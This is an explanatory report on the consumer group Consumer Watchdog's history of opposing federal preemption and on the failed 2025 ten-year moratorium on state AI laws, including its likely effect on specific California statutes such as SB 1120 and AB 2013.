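# Consumer Watchdog's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

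## Consumer Watchdog and state technology law before 2025

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit advocacy group in Los Angeles, known in California mainly for fighting insurance companies over their prices. In 2025 it opposed a moratorium in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. The group had already fought preemption in federal bills on self-driving cars in 2017 and on data privacy in 2022 and 2024.

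### Proposition 103 and the group's money

Harvey Rosenfield, a public interest lawyer, founded the organisation in 1985. It was first called The Network Project, became the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights in 1998 and took its present name in 2008, according to Consumer Watchdog's (2024) sworn filing to California's insurance commissioner.

Consumer Watchdog's reputation rests on Proposition 103, a ballot measure that Rosenfield wrote and California voters passed in 1988. The measure made the insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get the commissioner's approval before raising prices. Outside groups may join the proceeding to argue for a lower figure, and they can collect fees for doing so, which insurers pay and pass on to customers. Consumer Watchdog is the intervening group in about three-quarters of the cases where any group intervenes. The Los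 Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024) put its fees from this work at $11.6 million over two decades.

Insurers argue that the fees reward the group for fighting every application. The office of Ricardo Lara, the commissioner at the time, accused it of "defending its own piggy bank". Consumer Watchdog responds that it saved consumers $5.51 billion over the same period, a figure based on the difference between the increases insurers requested and those they got. Lara's spokesman objected that the department's own staff also negotiate those requests down, and the group plainly can't claim the whole difference. But the Los Angeles Times calculated that even if the group contributed only 0.3 per cent of the savings, it would have saved Californians millions more than the fees cost.

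Attorney and intervenor fees were Consumer Watchdog's largest source of funding from June 2022 to May 2024, at 42.46 per cent. Grants supplied 35.15 per cent, individual donors 19.55 per cent and investment income the rest. The group reported no grants from companies or governments. Of the roughly $2.16 million in foundation grants it listed, about $1.86 million came from the Sustainable Markets Foundation, the Schmidt Family Foundation's 11th Hour Project and the Tides Foundation. The organisation is small, with revenue of $3.75 million in 2022.

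Jamie Court is Consumer Watchdog's president and board chair. Carmen Balber, the executive director, previously ran its Washington office for four years. Justin Kloczko, a former newspaper reporter who follows technology and privacy according to the group's *Staff* page, wrote most of its material on AI and preemption before 2025. By mid-2024 the group had published three reports on algorithms, automated decision-making and AI, and had pressed California's privacy agency to give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. The group has no members in the legal sense, so its positions are those of its staff and five-person board.

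### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute, which is called express preemption. It did this for airlines in 1978, when it barred states from making rules about "rates, routes, or services". *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) compares that episode with today's arguments over AI.

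Conflict preemption needs no such words. It applies when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, illustrates the point with a Supreme Court hypothetical about avocados. Suppose federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 per cent oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8 per cent. No avocado satisfies both rules, and the state's rule gives way. (Federal law can also occupy a whole field, as it does with nuclear safety, and then even a state rule that agrees with it may fall.)

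How much power a state loses to a federal rule depends on whether the rule sets a minimum, which advocates call a "floor", or a maximum, which they call a "ceiling". The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, is a floor, so every bank must meet it but a state may demand more. Federal car safety rules have sometimes worked as a ceiling. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint and the claim would have taken that choice away.

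In *Geier*, the statute's own preemption clause did not reach the claim, but the Court treated the federal standard as a ceiling because of the regulators' purposes. Eleven years later, it let a state claim proceed because giving manufacturers a similar choice, between types of rear seatbelt, had not been an important federal aim. Anyone who wants to keep a strict state law therefore has reason to distrust a federal bill that doesn't mention stricter state rules, and is safer with one that expressly preserves them.

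California has a particular stake in federal preemption because it often legislates first. In the early 1960s it issued the country's first limits on car exhaust, in response to smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers wanted a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, and in 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. Less than a month after Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred state labels and replaced them with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a "far weaker" federal standard.

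In both cases Congress at least supplied a federal rule, as it usually does. The 2017 bills on self-driving cars departed from that practice.

### Self-driving cars and privacy

In July 2017, a House subcommittee took up a bill that would have stopped states from regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles. Consumer Watchdog asked the seven Californians on the parent Energy and Commerce Committee to block it, according to Auto Connected Car's *House Bill Will Undermine California’s Autonomous Driving Laws* (2017). California already had rules for testing such cars on public roads, while the federal government had no safety standards for them.

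The House passed the measure, the SELF DRIVE Act, later that year on a voice vote. In *House “Bipartisan” Robot Car Bill Threatens Highway Safety, Consumer Watchdog Warns*, John M. Simpson objected that preempting the states without federal rules in place "leaves us at the mercy of manufacturers". Simpson, who then ran the group's privacy project, also called the industry's main argument, that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation, nonsense. He said that if the federal road safety agency wrote real standards for these vehicles, they would automatically preempt state safety rules, and that the agency should start writing them. The group made the same complaint about the Senate's companion bill, the AV START Act.

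Simpson's position was narrower than it sounds. He accepted that a federal safety standard could displace California's. What he opposed was displacement by nothing.

Consumer Watchdog had to go further in opposing the privacy bills, because they did contain federal rules. California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020 with a ballot measure, the California Privacy Rights Act. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have given all Americans privacy rights and overridden much of California's law. Balber argued against it in Consumer Watchdog's *How Consumers Lose If California’s Landmark Privacy Law is Preempted*. Her central point was that the 2020 measure forbids the legislature to weaken California's protections without the voters' consent, so the law "cannot be weakened –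 except by Congress".

Proposition 103 is similarly protected from the state legislature, and Consumer Watchdog has sued to overturn state acts that did not further the measure's purpose. But a ballot measure has no protection against an act of Congress, which largely explains why a California group works on federal bills.

Balber also objected on practical grounds that Californians would lose protections already in force, then wait two years or more for the Federal Trade Commission to write new rules. The commission would get no new money for enforcement, while California's privacy agency was guaranteed $10 million a year. She also compared how the federal bill and California's law dealt with automated decision systems, meaning software that replaces or largely replaces human decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. The federal bill banned discriminatory results, which Balber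 praised, but let companies judge whether their own algorithms were biased. California's law would let people refuse the profiling altogether.

She proposed a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. She wrote that choosing between rights for Californians and rights for everyone was a "false choice", because federal privacy laws such as Gramm-Leach-Bliley already coexist with stronger state laws. This is true for banks, but her other example, the Clean Air Act, fits less well, because Congress took away every state's power to regulate car exhaust except California's.

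The harder problem with the floor is political. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears many state rules more than a single federal one. Food manufacturers accepted tough national nutrition labels on the condition that states could enforce the federal rules but not change them. A bill that leaves every state free to add requirements offers industry much less, and so may never pass. If it fails, people in states with no privacy law will remain unprotected so that California can stay free to have a strong one. Balber would presumably answer that a ceiling is very hard to lift afterwards. She warned that once Congress locked in a law, it might not return to the subject for decades.

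Consumer Watchdog and four other organisations (Consumer Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Consumer Protection Policy Center and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) made this case in a joint letter to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Kloczko wrote the next year in Consumer Watchdog's *Federal Data Privacy Preemption is Not Dead* that Pelosi "ultimately came out against the bill". The letter probably had little influence on her decision, because Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's attorney general and its privacy agency had raised similar objections, and the press release announcing the letter already quoted Pelosi insisting that California must keep enforcing its own privacy rights.

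The same dispute recurred in 2024 over the American Privacy Rights Act. On 22 May Kloczko wrote to the House committee's leaders for Consumer Watchdog (2024), asking for a law that "sets a floor and not a ceiling". He argued that preemption would wipe out progress in California and in nearly 20 other states with similar laws. The losses he listed included the rules on automated decisions that California's privacy agency was then drafting. So by the spring of 2024 the group was already defending state regulation of AI against Congress as part of its case on privacy law.

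None of these four federal bills became law.

### The California bills of 2024

On 26 April 2024, a month before that letter, Kloczko published *As Washington Stalls, CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy Bills*, a Consumer Watchdog survey of bills moving through the state legislature. Kloczko opened with the premise that Congress was passing less legislation than ever, and so the public was turning to the states "as a way to push forward change".

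Forty-one states passed 107 laws on AI in 2024, according to a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Most were narrow, covering subjects such as sexual imagery made without consent or AI in political advertising, and many only set up study bodies or funded research. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant duties for AI developers.

Kloczko's list included bills on browser privacy settings and on crash reports from self-driving cars. Three others dealt directly with AI:

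- AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made companies assess their automated decision systems for discrimination and let the state's Civil Rights Department investigate complaints. Bauer-Kahan told a committee that under existing civil rights law "you have to wait for a lot of harm" before anyone can act.
- AB 2655 was aimed at deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio, in elections. Kloczko noted that some legislators feared it would censor political speech. It became law, and a federal court later struck it down.
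- SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Developers would have had to take safety measures before release to prevent their models from enabling crime or weapons of mass destruction, and the attorney general could have sought penalties. Kloczko described this bill without endorsing it.

All three bills had only cleared a committee when Kloczko wrote, and two of them never became law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that AB 2930, which by then covered only employment, went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on 31 August. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Bauer-Kahan tried again with AB 1018. That bill faced more than 70 opponents, and she postponed it for a year in September 2025, according to CalMatters (2025). It returned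 in August 2026 in a much narrower form.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. Close to Kloczko's premise, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

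The two failed bills also differ under the distinction that Fu and Phillips-Robins draw. One covered decisions on jobs and mortgages, which states have long regulated and where local experiment has few drawbacks. The other, SB 1047, covered the development of large models, a national industry where they think the argument for a single federal rule is strongest. SB 1047 was therefore the better target for anyone who wanted Congress to step in, and supporters of preemption were still citing it as a warning in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed it.

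## The ten-year moratorium in Congress, May to July 2025

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Like the 2017 bill on self-driving cars, it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the budget bill by one vote, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. No statement, letter or press quotation from Consumer Watchdog about the moratorium has turned up for May to July 2025.

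### The House text

The moratorium was section 43201(c) of the budget bill. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, introduced it and said the country needed it to resolve a patchwork of state regulation. The committee approved it 30 to 24 along party lines on 14 May, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025).

For ten years, no state or local government could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. A legislature could still have passed AI laws, but the state could not have enforced them until 2035. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), by a firm that tracks state legislation, lists four kinds of law that the bill exempted:

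- laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to using AI;
- laws that streamlined licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people could adopt AI more easily;
- laws that imposed no requirement on AI concerning design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law;
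- laws that charged a fee or bond, if the charge was reasonable, reflected costs and treated AI like other systems.

Most of the argument over the bill's reach was about its exception for generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved, such as laws against fraud or discrimination. Under that exception, a state could probably still have sued a lender whose software rejected Black applicants because of their race, but it could not have required the lender to test the software for bias beforehand, because that requirement would have applied only to AI.

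Specialists who read the bill closely disagreed about what it covered. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, mentions another exception, for criminal provisions. MultiState's list omits it, and MultiState thought the moratorium would probably block laws creating specific crimes for AI-enabled fraud. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, told The Markup that one exception could reasonably be read to spare state privacy laws, but that nobody could count on the courts to read it that way.

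The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in the early hours of 22 May. Magid's *Clause in Budget Bill Could End State AI Regulations* reported the vote as 215 to 214. The bill ran to 1,116 pages, and IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025) described the moratorium as a two-sentence provision deep inside it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what House members thought about AI. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposed the moratorium, pointed out that bills of this size make members vote for or against everything at once, and that members usually vote with their party.

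### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the Republicans did not have 60. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue.

A ban on enforcing state laws does not spend or raise federal money. To connect the moratorium to federal spending, the House bill included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its technology with commercial AI. Supporters argued that state regulation could stop this money from achieving its purpose. Gus Rossi of Omidyar Network, which funds public interest AI projects, thought the argument would fail and told The Markup in May that the moratorium was very unlikely to get through the Senate. Ben Winters, a lawyer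 at the Consumer Federation of America, agreed.

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal grant programme for extending broadband. A state would have had to certify that it was complying with the moratorium before it could get its BEAD money. Because the moratorium was now a condition on federal grants, the committee could more plausibly describe it as a budget matter.

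It also meant a state could formally refuse, but few governors could have turned down BEAD money, which was worth about $850 million per state if divided evenly among the fifty. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on 12 June that civil rights groups including the NAACP had written a letter calling the arrangement "a false choice that no member of Congress should accept".

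Cruz then narrowed the condition. He renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said that a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose access only to $500 million in new broadband funds, or about $10 million per state, again assuming an even split. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the chamber's rules, accepted this. By 23 June the provision could go forward with a simple majority, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Dangerous Decision by Senate Parliamentarian* (2025).

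Democrats argued that the wording still put the full BEAD programme at risk, and the parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify it. MultiState called the distinction "huge", since a state might give up its share of $500 million to keep regulating AI but would find it much harder to give up its share of $42 billion.

Rossi and Winters were therefore wrong about the Byrd rule, though the rule did change the moratorium a good deal. If Cruz read the text correctly, a rich state could have declined the new money and kept enforcing its laws. California had passed more AI laws than any other state and could probably have afforded to decline. If it had, the patchwork that Guthrie complained about would have survived where it mattered most. If the Democrats were right, the threat to the states was nearly as large as before.

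### Consumer Watchdog and the wider opposition

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations against the moratorium. The coalition wrote to the House on 19 May (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025) and to the Senate on 25 June (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). In the second letter, it rejected any compromise in advance and called the BEAD condition "budgetary blackmail".

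Consumer Watchdog signed neither letter. Consumer Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse signed both. They were three of the four organisations that had joined Consumer Watchdog's 2022 letter to Nancy Pelosi.

The 2025 items in Consumer Watchdog's *Latest Privacy Releases* are about surveillance pricing, the practice of charging people different prices based on their personal data. Its *Privacy Video*, a log of press appearances, has no entry from May to July with a title about the moratorium. The nearest thing to a comment came on 24 July, three weeks after the Senate vote, when Justin Kloczko wrote in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that the Trump administration had that week announced "a virtual free pass" for companies developing AI. He was referring to a new announcement rather than the moratorium, in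 an article about California's rules.

Most of what Kloczko and his colleagues published in these months dealt with state matters. In May, Consumer Watchdog promoted AB 446, a California bill against surveillance pricing, and Kloczko wrote an opinion piece on surveillance pricing for the San Francisco Standard. He also accused the California Privacy Protection Agency of gutting its planned rules on automated decisions. On 1 July, the day of the Senate vote, the group posted an item about insurance claims after the Los Angeles fires. The group gave no reason for this focus, but it has a small budget and may have left opposing the moratorium to larger coalitions.

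The moratorium nevertheless threatened both of those state projects. MultiState listed bans on using AI to set retail prices and rights to opt out of automated decisions among the laws that the House text would almost certainly have blocked. The privacy agency, which Kloczko was attacking for weakening its rules, was also defending its power to make rules. It warned Congress on 12 May that the moratorium "could rob millions of Americans of rights they already enjoy". It wrote again on 23 June, jointly with privacy enforcers from other states, in *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

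Consumer Watchdog almost certainly opposed the moratorium, judging by its campaigns against the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024. But nothing found so far shows it campaigning against this provision while Congress was considering it.

State officials were among the earliest and most prominent opponents. On 16 May, two days after the committee vote, a bipartisan group of attorneys general led by California's Rob Bonta came out against the ban, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Forty of them signed a letter warning that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws in states run by both parties. Attorneys general enforce many of these laws, so they also had an institutional interest in the outcome.

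Seventeen Republican governors also objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes their complaint that Congress was "burying a provision" of this importance "without a thoughtful public debate". Their opposition was harder for Senate Republicans to dismiss than a letter from Demand Progress, and the BEAD condition would have affected their own states' budgets. The same page quotes 260 state lawmakers and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute.

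Child-safety groups worked mainly through public petitions and appeals to senators. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, announced on 17 June that more than 60,000 people had called on the Senate to let states enforce AI safety laws. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the organisers.

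Business groups supported the moratorium. In a 9 June letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), trade associations told Senate leaders that more than 1,000 state and local AI bills had already appeared that year.

### The Blackburn-Cruz deal and the vote

Democrats could not remove the moratorium by themselves, but by late June five Republican senators had raised concerns about it: Rick Scott, Josh Hawley, John Cornyn, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson. Hawley said he was willing to introduce an amendment to eliminate it, and he was working with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of conservative Republicans, also sent Senate Republicans a memo asking them to remove the moratorium, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*.

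Cruz tried to win over Blackburn of Tennessee. On the evening of 29 June, the two senators announced a deal that cut the ban from ten years to five. It exempted some laws, such as those protecting children or limiting deepfakes, News From The States reported.

The deal also introduced a new test that would still bar state laws if they placed a disproportionate burden on AI systems. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) quoted the phrase "disproportionately burdens" and argued that the senators had made the provision worse.

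The objection has force because a state law specifically about chatbots or deepfake software puts duties on AI that it doesn't put on anything else. A company could have argued that any such law, including the child-safety laws Blackburn wanted to save, burdens AI disproportionately. Courts might have rejected that argument in many cases, but states would have had to litigate it first.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made a similar complaint. She said the compromise gave AI and social media companies "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

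The deal lasted about a day. By the end of Monday Blackburn was leading an amendment to strike the moratorium altogether, with Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as co-sponsors. Blackburn said she appreciated Cruz's efforts to find language that would let states protect their citizens, but she no longer supported the result. EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the provision, reported in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) that the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 in the morning on 1 July.

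Reports differed on the length of the defeated moratorium. The Markup wrote that the Senate had already reduced it to five years. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) described a ten-year ban and a compromise that "would have" shortened it, which suggests that the five-year version never formally replaced the earlier one. The budget bill passed without either version.

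### Why it failed

The moratorium was less unpopular in the Senate than the final margin suggests. Only a handful of Republicans had opposed it publicly, but nearly all its supporters voted to remove it once the deal with Blackburn collapsed. According to The Markup, a small Republican rebellion was already enough to defeat the moratorium before then, because Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim. The Republican dissenters objected that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

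Campaigners gave more credit to public pressure. Winters told The Markup that the breadth of the opposition had been decisive, with the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all on the same side. Demand Progress (2025) reported that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. These organisations had an interest in claiming the victory, and the number of people who contacted Congress doesn't show that they changed any senator's position. Still, Blackburn agreed to a compromise on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday, while opponents were attacking its wording and urging senators to vote it down. Pressure probably contributed to her reversal, though it's hard to say whose.

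Opposition from the right probably mattered more, vote for vote, because the moratorium needed only a simple majority and could have passed even if every Democrat had voted against it. Mike Davis, who runs the conservative legal group the Article III Project, celebrated the result in Fox Business' *Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' has been handed a major victory* and said the provision would have handed the country's future to "Big Tech oligarchs". Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, welcomed the vote in similar terms.

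The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal policy institute, later blamed the drafting. It said Cruz's team had contorted the proposal to fit the reconciliation rules and used vague language that reached further than they publicly claimed. The parliamentarian had let the provision through, so the Byrd rule did not block it directly. But complying with the rule had brought broadband money into the proposal, which gave governors and senators from rural states another reason to worry. The dispute over how much money was at stake was still unresolved in the last week of June.

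Some of those who helped defeat the moratorium wanted Congress to regulate AI. In May, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). She objected that a moratorium would give Congress even less reason to pass its own law. After the vote, Cantwell said removing the provision gave the Senate time to write a national framework for AI.

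## What the moratorium would have done to California's AI laws

The House text would probably have stopped California from enforcing most of its AI-specific rules, while leaving its general laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy largely intact. Consumer Watchdog had argued for AI-specific rules in 2024 because it thought that waiting too long to regulate earlier technology had harmed the country.

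### The group's case for state laws

Consumer Watchdog published no known analysis of what the moratorium would have done to particular statutes. It argued for California's AI laws during the 2024 legislative session, a year before the House bill, mainly on the grounds that they would prevent harm. In an article on SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that Newsom later vetoed, the group wrote that a lack of protective laws had led to "disrupting elections and damaging people's mental health on a massive scale". It described the bill as an attempt to "stop a repeat of the past with AI". It was not surprised that technology companies opposed the bill, or that they predicted innovation would move to China.

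The argument is directly relevant to the moratorium, which would have allowed ordinary laws that punish harm after it happens but blocked laws that impose special duties on AI companies to prevent it.

### More than 20 laws and 30 bills

The Markup, part of CalMatters, reported in May 2025 that the moratorium would make more than 20 California laws unenforceable and threaten 30 pending bills. The count of laws includes only those signed in 2024, when California passed 22 AI bills, a figure that seems to come from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Markup had already reported the count of pending bills in March, in *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None* (2025).

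These are counts of AI legislation, and nobody had checked each law against the House text. One year's laws are also only part of the total. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* cites a Stanford count of 42 California AI laws over a decade, though that count dates from December 2025 and may include later laws. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* counted nearly 50 pending bills.

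Some of the 2024 laws would have survived. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, the paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) rated a sample of state laws as likely, possibly or unlikely to be preempted. Haykel rated SB 896, which governs how California's own agencies use generative AI, as unlikely because it doesn't appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. That rating is fairly persuasive, since Haykel's employer opposed the moratorium and had no reason to play down the damage. The House exception for criminal provisions would also have protected AB 1831, a 2024 law that extended California's child pornography offences to AI-made images.

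One of the 30 pending bills would have required insurers to report when they used AI to deny care. Under the moratorium, California could not have enforced it before 2035.

### Four laws on disclosure and automated decisions

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether it is protected by copyright and whether it includes AI-generated data. Haykel rated the law likely to be preempted. That seems hard to dispute, because the House text listed "documentation" among the requirements that a state could not impose only on AI.

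SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether the system made or altered an image, video or recording. They must also put a hidden marker in such content and give users the option of a visible label. An act signed in autumn 2025 postponed the law's start date from January to August 2026. Haykel thought the moratorium was likely to block this law too. Becker told The Markup that a delay of "a year or two or 10" would have "really negative consequences".

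AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. A clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them it used AI and explain how to reach a human. It doesn't have to include this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

Haykel did not rate AB 3030 but thought the moratorium would probably block two similar laws, a Utah law on telling consumers when they are dealing with generative AI and an Illinois law on telling job applicants when AI evaluates their video interviews. California could have argued that AB 3030 regulates messages rather than the software that writes them. Haykel thought that distinction might exempt a Wisconsin law on labelling political advertisements. The argument would probably have been weaker for AB 3030, which applies only when software has written the message and no professional has checked it.

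The fourth case is the California Consumer Privacy Act's provision on automated decisions, which the 2020 ballot measure added. It directs the state's privacy agency to write rules letting people opt out of automated decisions and see how a business uses their data to make them. Those rules were still a draft when Congress debated the moratorium. The agency adopted them on 24 July 2025, in the weakened form that Kloczko criticised, and businesses must comply from January 2027.

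Haykel rated a comparable opt-out in Texas's privacy law as only possibly at risk, because a court might have decided that the moratorium covered only laws mainly about AI, and Texas's law is mainly about personal data. Haykel thought this reading conflicted with the bill's plain words, however. California's position was weaker because it was writing separate rules for automated decisions. R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, which supported the moratorium, argued that it would "rightly limit" what the paper called "backdoor AI regulation" through new rules on automated decisions, while general privacy rules would survive.

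The rest of California's privacy law was therefore much safer from the moratorium. For example, the right to make a company delete your data applies whether or not the company uses AI. But Becker was unsure whether the moratorium would apply to his own law on deleting data held by brokers.

### SB 1120, clause by clause

SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs the software that health insurers use in deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may make that decision, and the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also make sure the software considers the individual patient's records and doesn't rely solely on data about groups.

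1. The ban covered automated decision systems, which the bill defined more broadly than most state laws do. It was enough for software to produce a score, classification or recommendation that would "materially influence" a human decision. A program that scores treatment requests does this even if a doctor has the last word.
2. The system had to have "entered into interstate commerce". Vendors sell such programs to insurers across the country, so most of them would have met this condition.
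3. The state law had to limit, restrict or otherwise regulate the system. SB 1120 forbids the software to deny care. California could have replied that it was regulating insurers, but Haykel thought an Illinois law restricting employers' use of AI in hiring was likely to fall.
4. The bill exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, streamlined procedures for adopting it or charged reasonable fees. SB 1120 does none of these things.
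5. It also exempted laws that placed no substantive requirement on AI, in areas such as performance or data handling, unless the requirement came from federal law or a generally applicable law. SB 1120 does regulate data handling, so California would have needed to show that its requirements were part of a generally applicable law. It could have pointed out that SB 1120 amended existing statutes on how insurers review treatment. Haykel raised the same question about a Tennessee law on imitating people's voices, and expected that the courts would have to settle it.
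6. The House version spared provisions that carried criminal penalties. Wilful violation of California's health plan statute is a crime, so SB 1120's rules for health plans might have survived. The matching rules for companies under the state's insurance code had no such protection, and the Senate version dropped the exception.

The moratorium would thus have seriously endangered SB 1120, though the law might have survived. California might also have invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which protects state insurance regulation from federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance.

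Patients would have lost less than the title of the Physicians Make Decisions Act might suggest, because California already had a general rule that only a qualified professional could deny treatment as medically unnecessary. That rule applied with or without software, so it would probably have survived. The state would have lost the Act's more detailed requirements about which records the software used and whether it treated patients fairly.

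### Would ordinary law have been enough?

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, said the attorneys general had misread it. He said in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) that state laws on deceptive business practices would remain enforceable "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence".

He was largely right about the wording. Rob Bonta, who led the attorneys general's campaign, has also said that existing law covers a great deal. In a letter to congressional leaders, Bonta cited his office's earlier guidance that AI companies must obey the state's consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws like any other business (California Attorney General, 2025).

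Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told a House hearing that traditional consumer law could not deal with every harm from AI. She cited Amazon, which had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely and justified this partly by their value for developing AI. But her example gives Obernolte some support, because federal agencies had brought a case against Amazon under a children's privacy law that isn't about AI, and Amazon settled.

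Demand Progress and its coalition gave a better answer in their May letter, arguing that without transparency rules, regulators would often be unable to see enough of an AI system to enforce even general laws against it. A job applicant rejected by a program can sue for discrimination, but first has to find out that a program was involved and have some reason to suspect that it discriminated. Disclosure requirements supply that information, and the moratorium would have blocked many of them. Obernolte was right about which laws would remain, but too optimistic about how well they would work.

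### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium mainly objected to the cost of obeying up to 50 different sets of rules. Obernolte said entrepreneurs would suffer most because they could not afford to follow all the rules. Haykel conceded much of this, writing that federal preemption could in principle spare small firms high compliance costs and legal confusion.

Opponents replied that most of the bills in this supposed patchwork had never become law. By one count in The Markup, 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills in 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) put the number enacted at 131 in 43 states since 2016, or about three per state. This was a fair answer to claims about 1,000 bills, but a weaker answer to concerns about future laws. New York University counted 107 laws in 2024 alone, which suggests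 that most were very recent, and a company planning ten years ahead had reason to expect many more.

In their June letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency and six state attorneys general called the patchwork "overstated" for another reason. They said that states copied from one another, so nearly 20 state privacy laws had turned out "remarkably consistent". That may be true of privacy, where legislatures had years to converge, but it was too early to tell for AI. Requirements could also overlap even within one state. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy Bills* noted that AB 2930's assessments of automated decisions had "many overlaps" with those in the privacy agency's draft rules. Kloczko did not treat this as a problem, but a business facing two similar assessments might have.

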